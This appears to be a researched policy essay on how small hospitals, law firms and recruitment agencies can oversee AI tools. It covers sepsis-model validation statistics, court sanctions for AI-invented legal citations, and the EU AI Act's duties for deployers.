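Results from elsewhere are a poor substitute for a local test. Epic, the largest US vendor of electronic health records, sells a sepsis model that gives each patient a score from 0 to 100 and alerts staff when the score passes a threshold. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested the model's second version on 227,091 patient encounters at four large health systems. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, one system needed a threshold of 14 and another needed 37, even though each had a version tuned to its own past patients. If a hospital needed a threshold of 14 to catch 60% of its cases but copied the threshold of 37, it could miss far more than 40% of them.

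A hospital that wants to know the model's sensitivity, meaning the share of true cases it flags, can work out how many cases it needs. If the sensitivity is about 80% and the hospital wants an estimate within 10 points at 95% confidence, the number is

n = 1.96² × 0.8 × 0.2 / 0.1² ≈ 62.

The 1.96 comes from the 95% confidence level, and 0.1 is the margin of error, or 10 points. Only patients who had sepsis count toward the 62. At 18 cases a year, the hospital needs almost three and a half years to reach that number. For a margin of 5 points it needs 246 cases, which takes nearly 14 years. The University of Michigan, one of the four systems that Wong and colleagues studied, recorded 1,345 cases in four months. The small hospital would need about 75 years to see that many.

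Epic released the first version of its sepsis model in 2018 and the second in 2022. At that pace, a hospital would finish the test with a 10-point margin shortly before the model became outdated, but would not finish the 5-point test in time. The hospital could save time by running the model on old records, if the vendor allows this and the records contain the right data. Five years of records would supply 90 cases, enough for the 10-point margin but not the 5-point one.

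Bias is even harder to measure. Suppose the model raises false alarms for 10% of patients without sepsis in one group and 15% in another. These rates are realistic. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that 12.4% of hospital stays without sepsis set off an alert. The hospital needs about 680 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the gap at the usual 5% significance level. If only one patient in ten belongs to the smaller group, it needs roughly 400 from that group, because the larger group supplies more data. Reaching that number would still take about seven years of admissions. A small hospital that reports testing its sepsis model for bias could probably have detected only a very large gap.

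The obstacle is smaller for common events. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) includes a study of a Texas health network where patients missed 23% of appointments. At that rate, a clinic with 5,000 appointments a year would have 1,150 no-shows. It could estimate a no-show model's sensitivity to within 5 points after about four months, even if the sensitivity were 50%, the value that requires the most data.

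Nong worries more about these administrative models than about clinical ones, because hospitals already have lawyers and quality staff overseeing clinical care. A model that speeds up referrals to debt collectors can ruin a patient financially, even though it won't cause a missed diagnosis. Yet hospitals tested billing models less often than inpatient risk models, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Not enough hospitals are testing their predictive AI models for accuracy, bias*. Among hospitals using predictive models, the share using them for billing rose from 36% in 2023 to 61% in 2024, faster than for any other use. Even a small hospital has enough data to test some of these neglected models.

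### Pooling cases

Twenty hospitals of this size see 360 sepsis cases a year, so together they would reach 246 in about eight months instead of the 14 years one hospital would need. They would not have to exchange patient records. The four systems in Wong and colleagues' study each ran the analysis on their own data and shared only the results. Someone has to write that analysis, and every hospital must be able to run it and must define sepsis in the same way. This gives small hospitals a reason to join organizations that pool staff as well as data.

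Pooling test results can reveal faults in a product that no small customer could find on its own. Patel and colleagues combined independent tests of Epic's models using a measure called AUROC. For a sepsis model, this is the probability that a patient who develops sepsis gets a higher score than one who doesn't, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83 for the first version of its sepsis model, but the pooled figure was 0.65 across 11 test results covering more than 900,000 patients. Epic's models for readmission and end-of-life care also did worse than the company had reported.

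The pooled figure of 0.65 is an average, and the model's performance varied by hospital. Individual results ranged from 0.54, barely better than chance, to 0.72, and both extremes came from a single study of nine hospitals. A small hospital that read only the pooled figure would not know which end of the range it was closer to.

The same thing can happen with the 20 small hospitals. Suppose the model catches 82% of cases at 19 of them but only 40% at the last, perhaps because its laboratory results reach the software late. The average is 79.9%, so the pooled test looks fine. In eight months the failing hospital contributes about 12 cases, of which the model misses about seven. Anyone who looked at that hospital's results separately would probably notice. However, there is also about a one in five chance that the model would miss six or more of 12 cases through bad luck in at least one of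 the other 19 hospitals. A poor result at one hospital is therefore a reason to investigate, but it doesn't prove that the model has failed there.

A pooled report is more useful to a small hospital if it shows how much results differ between sites. For this reason, *AI-Based Sepsis Prediction in Hospitalized Adults* emphasizes prediction intervals, which give the range in which the result at a new hospital will probably fall. This range can be wide even when researchers know the average very precisely. The vendor could probably run pooled tests at the lowest cost, but it would be evaluating its own product.

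### Checks that don't need a large sample

A small hospital can still check how a model works in its own building, starting with the data that go into it, which requires no statistics. Clinicians at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF), looked at a scheduling tool in their health record software that predicted which patients would miss appointments, so that the clinic could book someone else into the same slot. The tool's inputs included ethnicity, financial class and body mass index. If a patient marked as a likely no-show did turn up, both patients got less time with the doctor. The health system decided against double booking and instead offered likely no-shows flexible times, telehealth visits, and help with transport or childcare. UCSF is large and well staffed, but a small clinic could review the same inputs and reach the same conclusion if the vendor disclosed them. A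 federal rule that took effect in January 2025 required health IT companies to tell customers how they had validated such tools and what they had done to reduce bias.

The hospital can also check whether data arrive in time. Epic advises customers to disregard its sepsis scores in a patient's first hour if no blood count is available yet. At the four systems in Wong and colleagues' study, 10% to 30% of sepsis patients met the criteria for sepsis within that hour, so the model could give no usable warning for them. A hospital with a slow laboratory may do worse, and it can find out by measuring how long its own blood counts take.

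Having few patients makes it easier to review individual alerts. At the error rates in the study of 31,951 hospital stays that found 12.4% false alarms, a hospital with 600 admissions would get alerts for about 83 patients a year, 11 of them with sepsis and 72 without. That is fewer than two a week, so a nurse can look into every one and record who received the alert, how long they took to respond, whether they overrode it and why. The nurse can also record whether the doctor had already ordered antibiotics, because an accurate alert that arrives after treatment has started is no use. In Wong and colleagues' study, the typical warning before clinicians suspected sepsis ranged from 1.4 hours at one system to 7.1 hours at another.

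To find the cases that the model missed, the hospital has to identify its 18 or so sepsis patients from their charts and look up each patient's score, because reviewing alerts will not reveal them. The number of missed cases provides a crude test of accuracy. If the model catches 80% of cases, it will miss nine or more out of 18 less than once in 200 years. If it catches only 40%, it will miss that many in 87% of years. One year is therefore usually enough to discover that a model is failing badly. The hospital will probably not notice a smaller fault in that time, since a model that catches 65% of cases would miss nine or more in only about one year in seven.

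The hospital should check the model again whenever conditions change. *Artificial intelligence in corneal endothelial disease and endothelial keratoplasty*, a review of AI in eye care, recommends watching for new devices and procedures, shifts in the patient population, and patterns in staff overrides. Local staff are likely to know about a new blood analyzer before the model's vendor does.

The reviews would take about 39 hours a year, at 15 minutes per alert and an hour per sepsis case. They must be done by a nurse or doctor who knows the patients, but they require hardly any statistics. The software also has to keep the scores of patients who never set off an alert, because otherwise the hospital cannot tell how close the missed cases were to the alert threshold.

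## Small law firms and invented citations

A lawyer can check within minutes whether a court decision cited by an AI tool exists, whereas a small hospital needs years of cases to judge its sepsis software. Lawyers cite earlier decisions to support their arguments, and generative AI sometimes invents a case or a quotation from a real one, errors that courts call hallucinations. When someone notices a hallucination in a lawyer's filing, the judge often creates a more detailed public record than most other failures of AI oversight leave, setting out what the lawyer did, which checks the lawyer skipped and who has to pay.

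### Who files them

Damien Charlotin, who teaches legal data analysis in Paris, keeps a public database of these decisions. *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) reports that it held 2,334 cases in late November 2026. Charlotin writes in *AI Hallucination Cases* that he mainly includes decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on hallucinated material. The database therefore omits fake citations that no court discussed.

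The quarterly count fell during 2026, from 462 in the first quarter to 435 in the second and 376 in the third, with 117 so far in the fourth. Charlotin mostly credits better AI tools, and he doesn't think there are that many cases, all things considered. The fall may be smaller than it looks, because he seems to keep finding older decisions. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) gave his total as 712 at the end of 2025, but subtracting the 2026 cases from his latest total leaves 944 from before 2026.

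Most of the people who file invented citations have no lawyer. In October, Vaquill (2026), a company that sells legal data, counted 885 US entries in the database for people representing themselves and 587 for lawyers. The barrister Matthew Lee keeps a separate list of confirmed, suspected and disputed incidents in the UK. *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026) provisionally attributes 64% of them to people without a lawyer and 18% to lawyers or law firms.

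Nearly all the lawyers found to have filed invented citations come from small practices. In *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?*, Pfefferkorn looked up the firms behind 114 US cases decided by October 2025. Of the 129 firms and public offices, 50.4% were solo practices and 39.5% were firms with 2 to 25 lawyers.

Those figures don't prove that small firms are more careless, because small firms are so common. Pfefferkorn describes the legal profession as "dominated by small and solo practices." The comparison depends on what share of the lawyers who file in court work in such practices. If the share were 75%, for illustration, then 90% of the cases would mean that a small-firm lawyer was three times as likely to appear in the sample as a lawyer at a larger firm. If the share were 90%, there would be no difference. Large firms may also catch more of their invented citations before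 filing, since they have more people to read a draft.

### A criminal appeal in Kentucky

Courts usually don't name the AI tool a lawyer used, but ChatGPT is the one they name most often. Vaquill found a named tool in only 117 of the 587 US entries for lawyers, and in roughly 30 to 40 of those the tool was a product sold to lawyers. Such products caused problems in both of the cases that follow, one American and one English.

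The American ruling is *United States v. Farris* (2026), from the Sixth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Kentucky. Steven Howe, a lawyer with a 40-year career and no disciplinary record, was representing John Farris at public expense. Farris was appealing a sentence increase that he had received for playing a leading role in drug trafficking. Howe's office had recently acquired CoCounsel, an AI tool from the legal research service Westlaw. A staff member uploaded documents from the trial court, and CoCounsel produced a first draft of the brief. Howe spent six hours adding to it, then filed it without properly checking the authorities it cited.

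The judges became suspicious when they saw the file name, "CoCounsel Skill Results." They found three quotations in the brief that did not appear in the sources it cited, though the sources were real. The brief also cited an earlier case, *Washington*, as one in which the same court had reversed a similar increase, but the court had upheld that increase. Anyone who read the end of that decision would have seen the mistake.

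The court refused to pay Howe for the appeal, took him off the case and sent its opinion to the officials who handle discipline. It held that lawyers must verify what they cite whatever tool they use, even one "sponsored by trusted legal technology providers." Howe had also been wrong to leave supervision of the AI's work to "staff" instead of doing it himself or giving it to another lawyer. Farris, who was not at fault for this, had to wait while a new lawyer wrote new briefs.

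### A university's lawyers in Birmingham

In the English case *Ndaryiyumvire v Birmingham City University* (Judge Charman, 2025), an application to amend the claim against the university cited two cases that do not exist. The references given for them were genuine but belonged to a compulsory purchase dispute and an immigration appeal. The university's solicitors could not find either case and asked for copies. The claimant's solicitor, Raphael Newton, withdrew the application and filed a new one.

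Newton said the cases came from the research function built into LEAP, his firm's practice management software. A colleague had drafted the application with it. Administrative staff then mistook the draft for a finished document, signed it and filed it while he was ill, so no lawyer checked it. His firm had used LEAP for more than six years. He had attended training on it, but said nobody had warned him that it could produce fictitious cases. He also pointed out that LEAP was a partner of the Law Society, the solicitors' professional body, and that more than 2,700 UK firms used it.

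Charman accepted that using LEAP was probably reasonable. He said the problem was "what was done with the product of LEAP," and that time pressure never excuses filing an inaccurate document. He ordered the firm to pay the costs the university had wasted on the matter. According to Legal Futures' *Judge blames law firm not solicitor for fake AI cases*, he called the episode "in substance a failure of management" and did not separately refer Newton to the regulator.

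LEAP came up again six months later in *Rodney v Gee'z Micro Bar & Pitstop*, where a paralegal had used several electronic research tools, including LEAP's, to summarize cases for an appeal (Grimshaw, 2026). The solicitor in charge, who had qualified in 1995, read the summaries but did not look up the cases. One summary gave a case's relevance as "your client was a litigant in person," apparently the software's advice to the lawyer, which nobody had removed. The judge said that "even the most simple of checks" would have exposed the errors. Legal Futures' *Judge refers solicitors to SRA for fake AI-generated cases* reports that he referred the matter to the Solicitors Regulation Authority.

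### The lawyer who signs is responsible

The rule behind these decisions is older than AI. A lawyer who puts a document before a court is responsible for what it says, whoever wrote it. In US federal civil cases, Rule 11 attaches this responsibility to the lawyer's signature. The leading English judgment on AI, *Ayinde*, which Charman quotes, requires lawyers to check AI research against authoritative sources such as official law reports. It compares this duty to a lawyer's responsibility for a trainee's work.

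In *UK v Secretary of State for the Home Department* (2026), an immigration decision, the Upper Tribunal said it made no difference whether "a hapless trainee" or ChatGPT had put in the false citation. The judges thought a supervisor who misses a junior's invented case is likely to be more at fault than a lawyer who misses their own, because the supervisor also fails to train the junior. Lawyers who apply to that tribunal for judicial review must now sign a statement that each case they cite exists, can be found using the reference given, and supports the point they are making. One US state has adopted a similar rule, according to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026).

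The tribunal warned mainly about "non-specialist" AI and spoke favorably of legal software. The Kentucky and Birmingham cases suggest that this distinction is unsafe to rely on. A lawyer who has paid for a specialist tool has more reason to trust it, and so may check its output less.

The fines are usually modest. Vaquill found a dollar figure in 158 of the US entries for lawyers, with a median of $3,000. The Fifth Circuit (2026) ordered one lawyer to pay $2,500, partly because she had not been forthcoming when it asked what had happened. McGuireWoods' *California Appellate Court Issues $10K Sanctions in State's First Published Opinion* (2025) reports a $10,000 sanction for briefs full of invented quotations. Some lawyers pay much more. Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K* describes a New York judge who ended a case as a sanction for false citations, then ordered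 the lawyer responsible to pay nearly $39,000 to the lawyers who had uncovered them.

None of these rulings made an AI vendor pay. The English rules on wasted costs allow an order against a "legal representative," which a software company is not, and LEAP was not a party to the Birmingham case. A firm that felt misled about its software would have to sue the vendor separately, and the contract may limit what the vendor owes. Pfefferkorn holds lawyers responsible for every word they file, but she also wants vendors to stop overselling their tools and hiding the faults.

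### How long the checking takes

Suppose that an AI tool invents 1% of the cases it cites, and that each error is independent of the others. The chance that a brief with 20 citations contains at least one invented case is

1 − 0.99²⁰ ≈ 0.18,

or 18%. If the tool is ten times better and invents only 0.1%, the chance falls to 2%. But a lawyer who files 50 such briefs cites 1,000 cases, and the chance that at least one of those is invented is

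1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63.

Real errors tend to come in batches. The Sixth Circuit Appellate Blog describes two Tennessee lawyers whom the court sanctioned over more than 24 fake citations in one set of appeals. If a tool with a 1% error rate always invented cases four at a time, only about 5% of briefs would contain any, instead of 18%. Those briefs would be more embarrassing but easier to catch, since checking a few citations would often reveal the problem.

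The 1% and 0.1% are only illustrations. In the best-known tests, Magesh and colleagues found that specialist legal research tools hallucinated in 17% to 33% of answers. Those rates are per answer, not per citation, and they date from 2024, so they describe products that vendors have since replaced or improved. We can't calculate a current rate from Charlotin's database because nobody knows how many filings lawyers now draft with AI, or how many errors go unnoticed.

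A lawyer doesn't need to know how often the tool invents cases, though, because checking every citation will catch them. At five minutes each, checking 20 citations takes 100 minutes. Howe spent six hours on the draft of his main brief. If it had 20 citations, checking them all would have added a little over a quarter to that time.

Checking citations is feasible for a small law firm, unlike the statistical monitoring that a small hospital cannot manage. One lawyer can check each citation in a brief separately against a published judgment, without pooled data or knowledge of how the software works. Opposing lawyers also have a reason to look for mistakes, as the university's solicitors did, whereas no one checks the interview transcript of a rejected job applicant. These differences make it easier to justify placing the duty on the deployer.

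It also helps that lawyers had to read the cases they cited even before AI could find them. The 100 minutes are therefore mostly work they already had to do, which the software cannot safely remove.

Still, fines alone give a lawyer little reason to check citations once the tool rarely invents cases. Checking 50 briefs takes about 83 hours, which costs $25,000 at $300 an hour. At an error rate of 0.1%, that work would find about one invented case. The median fine for filing it would be $3,000, if anyone noticed. Much of the harm falls on other people: the client whose appeal has to start again, and the opponent and judge who search for a case that doesn't exist. Professional discipline, which can take away a lawyer's livelihood, is a stronger reason to check than the typical fine.

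### What small practices lack

Checking that cited cases exist takes time and a case database, and small practices are short of both. The lawyers in *Mata v. Avianca*, the 2023 New York case that made the problem famous, turned to ChatGPT and later told the court that their firm's limited research subscription had made it hard to find federal decisions. Gatehouse Chambers, a set of London barristers, says that many smaller firms have resorted to free AI tools, which carry greater risks.

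English courts have given little weight to the argument that lawyers lacked access to paid legal databases. In *Ayinde*, the court said this might offer "marginal mitigation" at most, since the lawyer could have searched the National Archives' free website or gone to a law library. Paid software also did not always prevent invented citations. Howe's practice already paid for Westlaw's AI tool, and Newton's firm paid for software he called expensive.

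Lack of time is the better argument. Pfefferkorn points to heavy caseloads, too little support, and illness or caring duties that compete with work. A large firm can hand a brief to someone else when a lawyer falls ill, but a lawyer working alone must draft, check and sign it. Such a lawyer can ask for more time or cite fewer cases. Citing ten instead of twenty halves the checking and nearly halves the risk. Asking another chatbot whether a case is real is no substitute for checking it. In *Mata* the lawyers produced copies of the missing opinions, which ChatGPT had also invented. When the Upper Tribunal's judges asked Google's AI about a fictitious case, it named different judges depending on how they phrased the question.

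Ordinary software could do part of the checking without generating any text, by looking up each reference in a database of judgments and searching the judgment for the quoted words. Charlotin sells his own reference checker, and Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, in *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?*, consider automatic checks as a way to spare the courts. A vendor that owns a case database could run such a check on every customer's drafts, probably far more cheaply than thousands of small firms could do it by hand. For invented cases and quotations, the vendor may well be the cheapest cost avoider, even though the courts penalize the lawyer.

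Such a program would have flagged Newton's two cases and Howe's three quotations. It would probably have missed Howe's mistake about *Washington*, a real case with a correct reference, because finding that mistake required reading the decision.

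## The EU AI Act: the same duties for deployers of every size

In the citation cases, courts penalized the lawyers, and no vendor had to pay. The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, instead imposes duties on both vendor and deployer before anything goes wrong. Most of these duties concern high-risk systems, which face stricter rules because of the decisions they influence. Article 26 sets out the deployer's duties and makes no exception for small organizations.

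Suppose a recruitment agency with 20 staff buys software that ranks job applicants. Annex III of the Act lists software that filters job applications or evaluates candidates as high-risk, according to *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a copy of the Act in which the law firm Osborne Clarke marks the latest changes. A vendor can avoid the high-risk rules if its product poses no significant risk, for instance because it only performs a narrow procedural task. But this exception never covers software that profiles people, and a tool that scores applicants on their likely performance almost certainly does that.

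The agency's duties begin on December 2, 2027. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a regulation that amends the Act, postponed them from August 2026.

### What the agency must do, and what its vendor owes it

Each of the agency's main duties depends on something that only the vendor can supply.

| The agency's duty under Article 26 | What it needs from the vendor | Where the Act obliges the vendor |
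|---|---|---|
| Use the tool according to its instructions | Clear instructions that cover the tool's purpose, accuracy and known weaknesses | Articles 13 and 15 |
| Assign competent people with the authority to oversee it | Controls that let a person understand, override and stop the tool | Article 14 |
| Make sure that any input data it controls are relevant and representative | Specifications for the input data | Article 13 |
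| Monitor the tool, and suspend it if it poses a risk | Logs, advice on what to look for, and news of faults | Articles 12, 13 and 20 |
| Report serious incidents | A contact address, and a procedure for handling reports | Articles 13 and 17 |
| Keep logs for at least six months | Software that records events, and a way to collect the records | Articles 12 and 13 |
| Inform workers and applicants | An accurate account of what the tool does | Article 13 |

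The vendor must test the tool before selling it and state the results in the instructions. Article 26 doesn't require the agency to test the tool's accuracy on its own applicants, but the agency must monitor the tool "on the basis of the instructions for use," so the vendor largely decides how much monitoring its customers must do.

This helps a small agency that wouldn't know how to design a monitoring program, but it also lets a vendor pass work on to the agency. Article 14 allows the vendor to build in safeguards, specify safeguards for the deployer to carry out, or do both. In the interview-scoring example, the vendor could build in a warning about poor audio, or it could instruct customers to listen to every recording. An agency that ignored that instruction would be in breach.

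Article 9 requires the vendor to reduce risks through design as far as is technically feasible, and to consider how much technical knowledge and training it can expect its customers to have. A vendor that sells to 20-person agencies therefore shouldn't write instructions that assume a data science team. The rule doesn't yet apply, so it's unclear how strictly regulators will enforce it.

The instructions must report accuracy for particular groups of people only "when appropriate." An agency with many applicants who are older or write in a second language should therefore ask for those figures before it buys the system.

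**Assigning reviewers.** The people who oversee the tool need competence, training, authority and support. A junior recruiter who has to ask the owner before overruling a ranking lacks that authority. The vendor must enable reviewers to interpret the output, disregard it and stop the tool. Article 26 leaves the agency free to organize its own staff, so one person can oversee the tool alongside other work.

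**Controlling input data.** The agency is responsible only for data it controls, such as the job description it enters and the résumés it uploads. If it tells the tool to look for people like a client's current staff, who are nearly all young men, the agency has chosen unrepresentative data. If the vendor trained the model on unrepresentative data, the vendor is responsible under Article 10.

**Monitoring and reporting.** If the agency has reason to think that the tool poses a risk even when used as instructed, it must suspend its use and inform the regulator and the vendor or distributor. It must report any serious incident immediately, starting with the vendor. Under the Act, serious incidents include breaches of EU laws that protect fundamental rights, so discrimination against applicants could qualify even if nobody is physically hurt.

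The agency may struggle to notice discrimination, though. It can compare how the tool ranks men and women, but comparing by ethnicity or health requires data that EU privacy law specially protects. The new Article 4a allows deployers to use such data to detect bias when strictly necessary and under strict safeguards, but doesn't require them to check for bias.

Under Article 20, a vendor that discovers its product breaks the rules must correct, withdraw, disable or recall it, and inform deployers where applicable. One agency's report can therefore lead the vendor to fix the product for every customer.

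**Keeping logs.** The agency must keep the tool's logs if it controls them. With an online subscription, the vendor probably controls them, and Article 19 then requires the vendor to keep them for at least six months. Regulators can demand those logs under Article 21, but neither article expressly entitles the agency to a copy, so it should ask for one in the contract. If the logs are kept for only six months, the records that would explain a ranking could be gone before an employer can judge the new hire. The Act requires a longer period if the tool's purpose calls for one, but it doesn't define that period for recruitment.

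**Informing people.** The agency must tell applicants that it uses the tool to make, or help make, decisions about them. If it also employs temporary workers and uses the tool to assign them to jobs, it must inform them and their representatives beforehand. People affected by a decision can complain to a regulator and obtain an explanation, according to Eduverse's *Artificial Intelligence Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689)*. The agency will probably need the vendor's help to explain a low ranking. But the vendor must describe the tool's features for explaining its output only "where applicable," and some tools may have no such features.

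If the vendor supplies poor instructions, the agency can complain to the regulator, which can fine the vendor. A fine doesn't compensate the agency, which would have to seek compensation under its contract or liability law, including the EU's Product Liability Directive.

### Whether the reviewer can do the job

Article 26 assumes that a competent person with enough authority can catch the tool's mistakes. Ben Green (2022) disputes this assumption in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, a review of 41 policies that call for human oversight. Green argues that people often cannot provide that oversight. They defer to algorithms that are wrong, and when they overrule one, they are often mistaken. The policy may then do harm by making a faulty system look safe and shifting the blame for its errors to the reviewer. Green wrote about governments, but recruiters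 face the same difficulty.

Newer experiments on hiring mostly support Green. In *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025), 528 people chose candidates for various jobs with or without advice from a simulated AI. With no advice or unbiased advice, they chose candidates of different races at equal rates. When the AI favored one race, they favored the same candidates up to 90% of the time. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024), 1,400 professionals in Italy and Germany who made hiring or lending decisions were as likely to follow a discriminatory AI as one designed to be fair.

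All of these participants were free to reject the AI's advice, so the authority to overrule it isn't enough on its own. Article 14 also calls for vendors to help reviewers stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. But a recruiter who knows about this tendency still has to work out which rankings are wrong.

Other evidence is more encouraging. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) studied child welfare workers whose software displayed some risk scores incorrectly because of a glitch. The workers were less likely to follow the software when the score was wrong, although nobody had told them about the glitch. They had other information about the families to check the score against.

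Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) found a similar pattern when they combined 106 experiments in *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful*. On average, people working with AI did worse than whichever of the two was better alone. The combination tended to do better than either alone on tasks where the person outperformed the AI. This suggests that human review works when the reviewer knows something the AI doesn't, or can look up the right answer, as a lawyer can with a citation. A recruiter who sees only a résumé and its score has neither advantage.

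The agency can improve its chances by changing the reviewer's task. Suppose it fills 100 vacancies a year and gets 200 applications for each, or 20,000 applications. Reviewing them all at five minutes each would take 1,667 hours, about one full-time job in an agency of 20. Reviewing only the top ten for each vacancy would take 83 hours, but the reviewer would never see a good candidate whom the tool had ranked near the bottom.

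A recruiter could instead read a random sample of 400 low-ranked applications without seeing their scores, and mark the ones worth an interview. This would take 33 hours. If 2% of the low-ranked applicants deserved an interview, the recruiter could expect to find about eight of them. Hiding the scores prevents the tool from influencing the recruiter, but doesn't correct for the recruiter's own prejudices. Article 26 doesn't prescribe this method, but it doesn't require a person to check every ranking either.

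Green proposes that a government agency should have to show evidence that its form of oversight works before it adopts an algorithm. A small recruiter could hardly produce such evidence, but a vendor could do so once for all its customers by planting errors in rankings and counting how many of the errors recruiters notice. Article 14 requires vendors to design systems that people can oversee effectively, but it doesn't expressly require this kind of test. Without one, neither the vendor nor the recruiter would know whether the design had succeeded.

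### When the agency becomes a vendor

Under Article 25, a deployer takes on the vendor's duties if it does any of the following:

- puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system that is already on the market
- makes a substantial modification to such a system
- changes the purpose of a system that wasn't high-risk so that it becomes high-risk.

An agency could do the first by offering the ranking tool to clients under its own brand, even if it hasn't changed the code. It might do the second by retraining the tool on its own past placements, unless the vendor had planned for this when it assessed the product. Merely adjusting settings the vendor provided shouldn't count.

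The third is the easiest mistake for a small firm to make. Say the agency finds specialist software too expensive and sets up a general-purpose chatbot to rank résumés. If the chatbot's maker did not intend it for recruitment, the agency has arguably changed its purpose and become the vendor of a high-risk system. The agency would then need a risk management system, technical documentation, a formal assessment that the system meets the Act's requirements, and an entry in the EU's database, which is far more work than using the specialist software would have involved.

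The Act is less clear about one recruiter pasting a few résumés into a chatbot on a single afternoon. It doesn't specify how much use amounts to a change of purpose, and the Commission has to issue guidelines on applying Article 25. The Act defines a system's intended purpose partly by the vendor's promotional material, so a vendor that advertises its chatbot for screening applicants will find it hard to argue that the agency invented this use.

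The original vendor must help a customer that becomes a vendor in this way. The Omnibus specifies that the original vendor must supply technical documentation, disclose known limitations and give access for testing. A regulator can fine it for failing to cooperate. But the duty does not apply if the original vendor has clearly prohibited customers from turning its product into a high-risk system. A chatbot company can therefore avoid the duty with a sentence in its terms of use, and an agency that overlooked that sentence would have all of a vendor's duties without any right to the information it needs to fulfill them.

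### Who must assess effects on fundamental rights

Article 27 requires some deployers to assess, before first using a high-risk system, how it could affect people's fundamental rights. The requirement applies to public bodies, private organizations that provide public services, and anyone who uses AI to assess creditworthiness or to price life and health insurance. Systems for critical infrastructure, such as the water supply, are exempt.

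A public school that uses AI to decide admissions must carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment, however few pupils it has. It must describe how and how often it will use the system, whom the system will affect and how it might harm them. It must also explain who will oversee the system and what happens if something goes wrong, including how people can complain. It then sends the results to the regulator. An ordinary recruitment agency doesn't have to do this assessment, though it might if it provided a public service, such as running a job placement scheme for a local authority.

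A small school can reuse an earlier assessment from a similar case, or one the vendor has carried out. The EU's AI Office must also produce a questionnaire to simplify the task, and the Omnibus lets deployers refer to relevant parts of any assessment they may have made under privacy law. These measures should save a good deal of writing, but the school still has to supply local facts that a vendor in another country doesn't know, such as whether the school has anyone to answer complaints during the summer holidays.

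### What small size changes

Article 26 imposes the same duties on deployers of every size, although some commercial guides claim that it lightens them for small deployers. It contains no size threshold or reference to small firms, and the Omnibus didn't change it. The article requires "appropriate" measures, which gives a small agency some room to argue that a simple arrangement is enough, but a large company can make the same argument.

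The guides may have confused deployers with vendors. The Act has real concessions for small vendors:

- Article 11 lets them use a simplified form for their technical documentation.
- Article 17 makes the detail of their quality management system depend on the size of the organization.
- Article 63 lets small and medium-sized enterprises (SMEs), broadly those with fewer than 250 staff, comply with parts of that system in a simplified way.
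- Article 62 gives SMEs lower fees for official assessments of their products, and priority access to regulatory sandboxes, in which vendors develop and test systems under a regulator's supervision.

None of this reduces the work of a recruitment agency that only uses the software. A concession to a small vendor could even leave the agency with a less thoroughly documented product, though the Act requires the level of protection to stay the same.

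Small deployers do benefit from lower limits on fines. For a breach of Article 26, a large company can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For an SME, the limit is the lower of the two. If the agency's turnover is €3 million, its maximum fine is €90,000, or €30,000 for giving a regulator misleading information. When setting a fine, regulators must also consider the organization's size, how responsible it was for the breach and whether it cooperated. An agency that reports a problem promptly should therefore face a smaller fine than one that hides it.

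The lower limit reduces the fines the agency can face, but it still has to do the same work. An applicant who misses out on a job also loses as much whether the agency has 20 staff or 20,000.

Article 99 sets maximum fines for breaches of Article 26, but not for breaches of Article 4, on staff training, or Article 27. Member states can still set their own penalties for breaches of those two articles. Each state also decides how far regulators may fine public bodies, so a school might face a fine in one country but not in another.

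Small deployers are also entitled to some help. Member states must organize training on the Act for SMEs, deployers and, where appropriate, local authorities, and give them channels for asking questions. The AI Office must provide templates and run a website with information about the rules. An agency's owner could fill in a good template in an afternoon, whereas drafting the same document from scratch might require a lawyer. But this help is mostly with paperwork, and it doesn't provide anyone to test the agency's software on its applicants or read the logs.

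### What the Digital Omnibus changed

The European Union published the Omnibus on July 24, 2026, and it took effect three days later. The new date is December 2, 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, including recruitment, and August 2, 2028 for AI that forms part of certain regulated products, such as medical devices. Both dates are fixed, but early commentary often describes the Commission's original proposal, under which the rules could have started sooner if the Commission confirmed that supporting standards were ready.

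The Omnibus also extended some SME concessions to small mid-caps, companies too large to be SMEs but with fewer than 750 staff. Those that are vendors can now use the simplified documentation form, and the lower limit now applies to most fines for small mid-caps. A mid-cap with a turnover of €100 million would pay at most €3 million for breaching Article 26, instead of €15 million. A 20-person agency gains nothing, because it already had the lower limit.

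The change to Article 4 does affect small deployers, and it already applies. The article concerns AI literacy, the skills and knowledge that staff need to use AI sensibly. Deployers originally had to do their best to ensure a "sufficient level" of it. They now have to take measures to support its development, but don't have to guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. The Commission had wanted to replace the firms' duty with one for governments to encourage training, but the final law kept a duty for firms. The European Union justified the softer wording partly by citing the burden on smaller enterprises.

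The softer rule offers limited relief to an agency with a high-risk tool, because from December 2027 Article 26 will require the people overseeing that tool to have the necessary competence and training. The rule mainly helps with tools that are not high-risk, such as a chatbot that drafts job advertisements.

The European Union officially justified the delay on the grounds that technical standards weren't ready and some countries had been slow to set up their regulators. It concluded that keeping the original date risked a significant increase in costs. This argument is especially strong for small firms. A large company can pay lawyers to interpret a vague requirement and can redo the work when a standard appears, but a 20-person agency is better off waiting until vendors have a standard to follow and regulators are available to answer questions.

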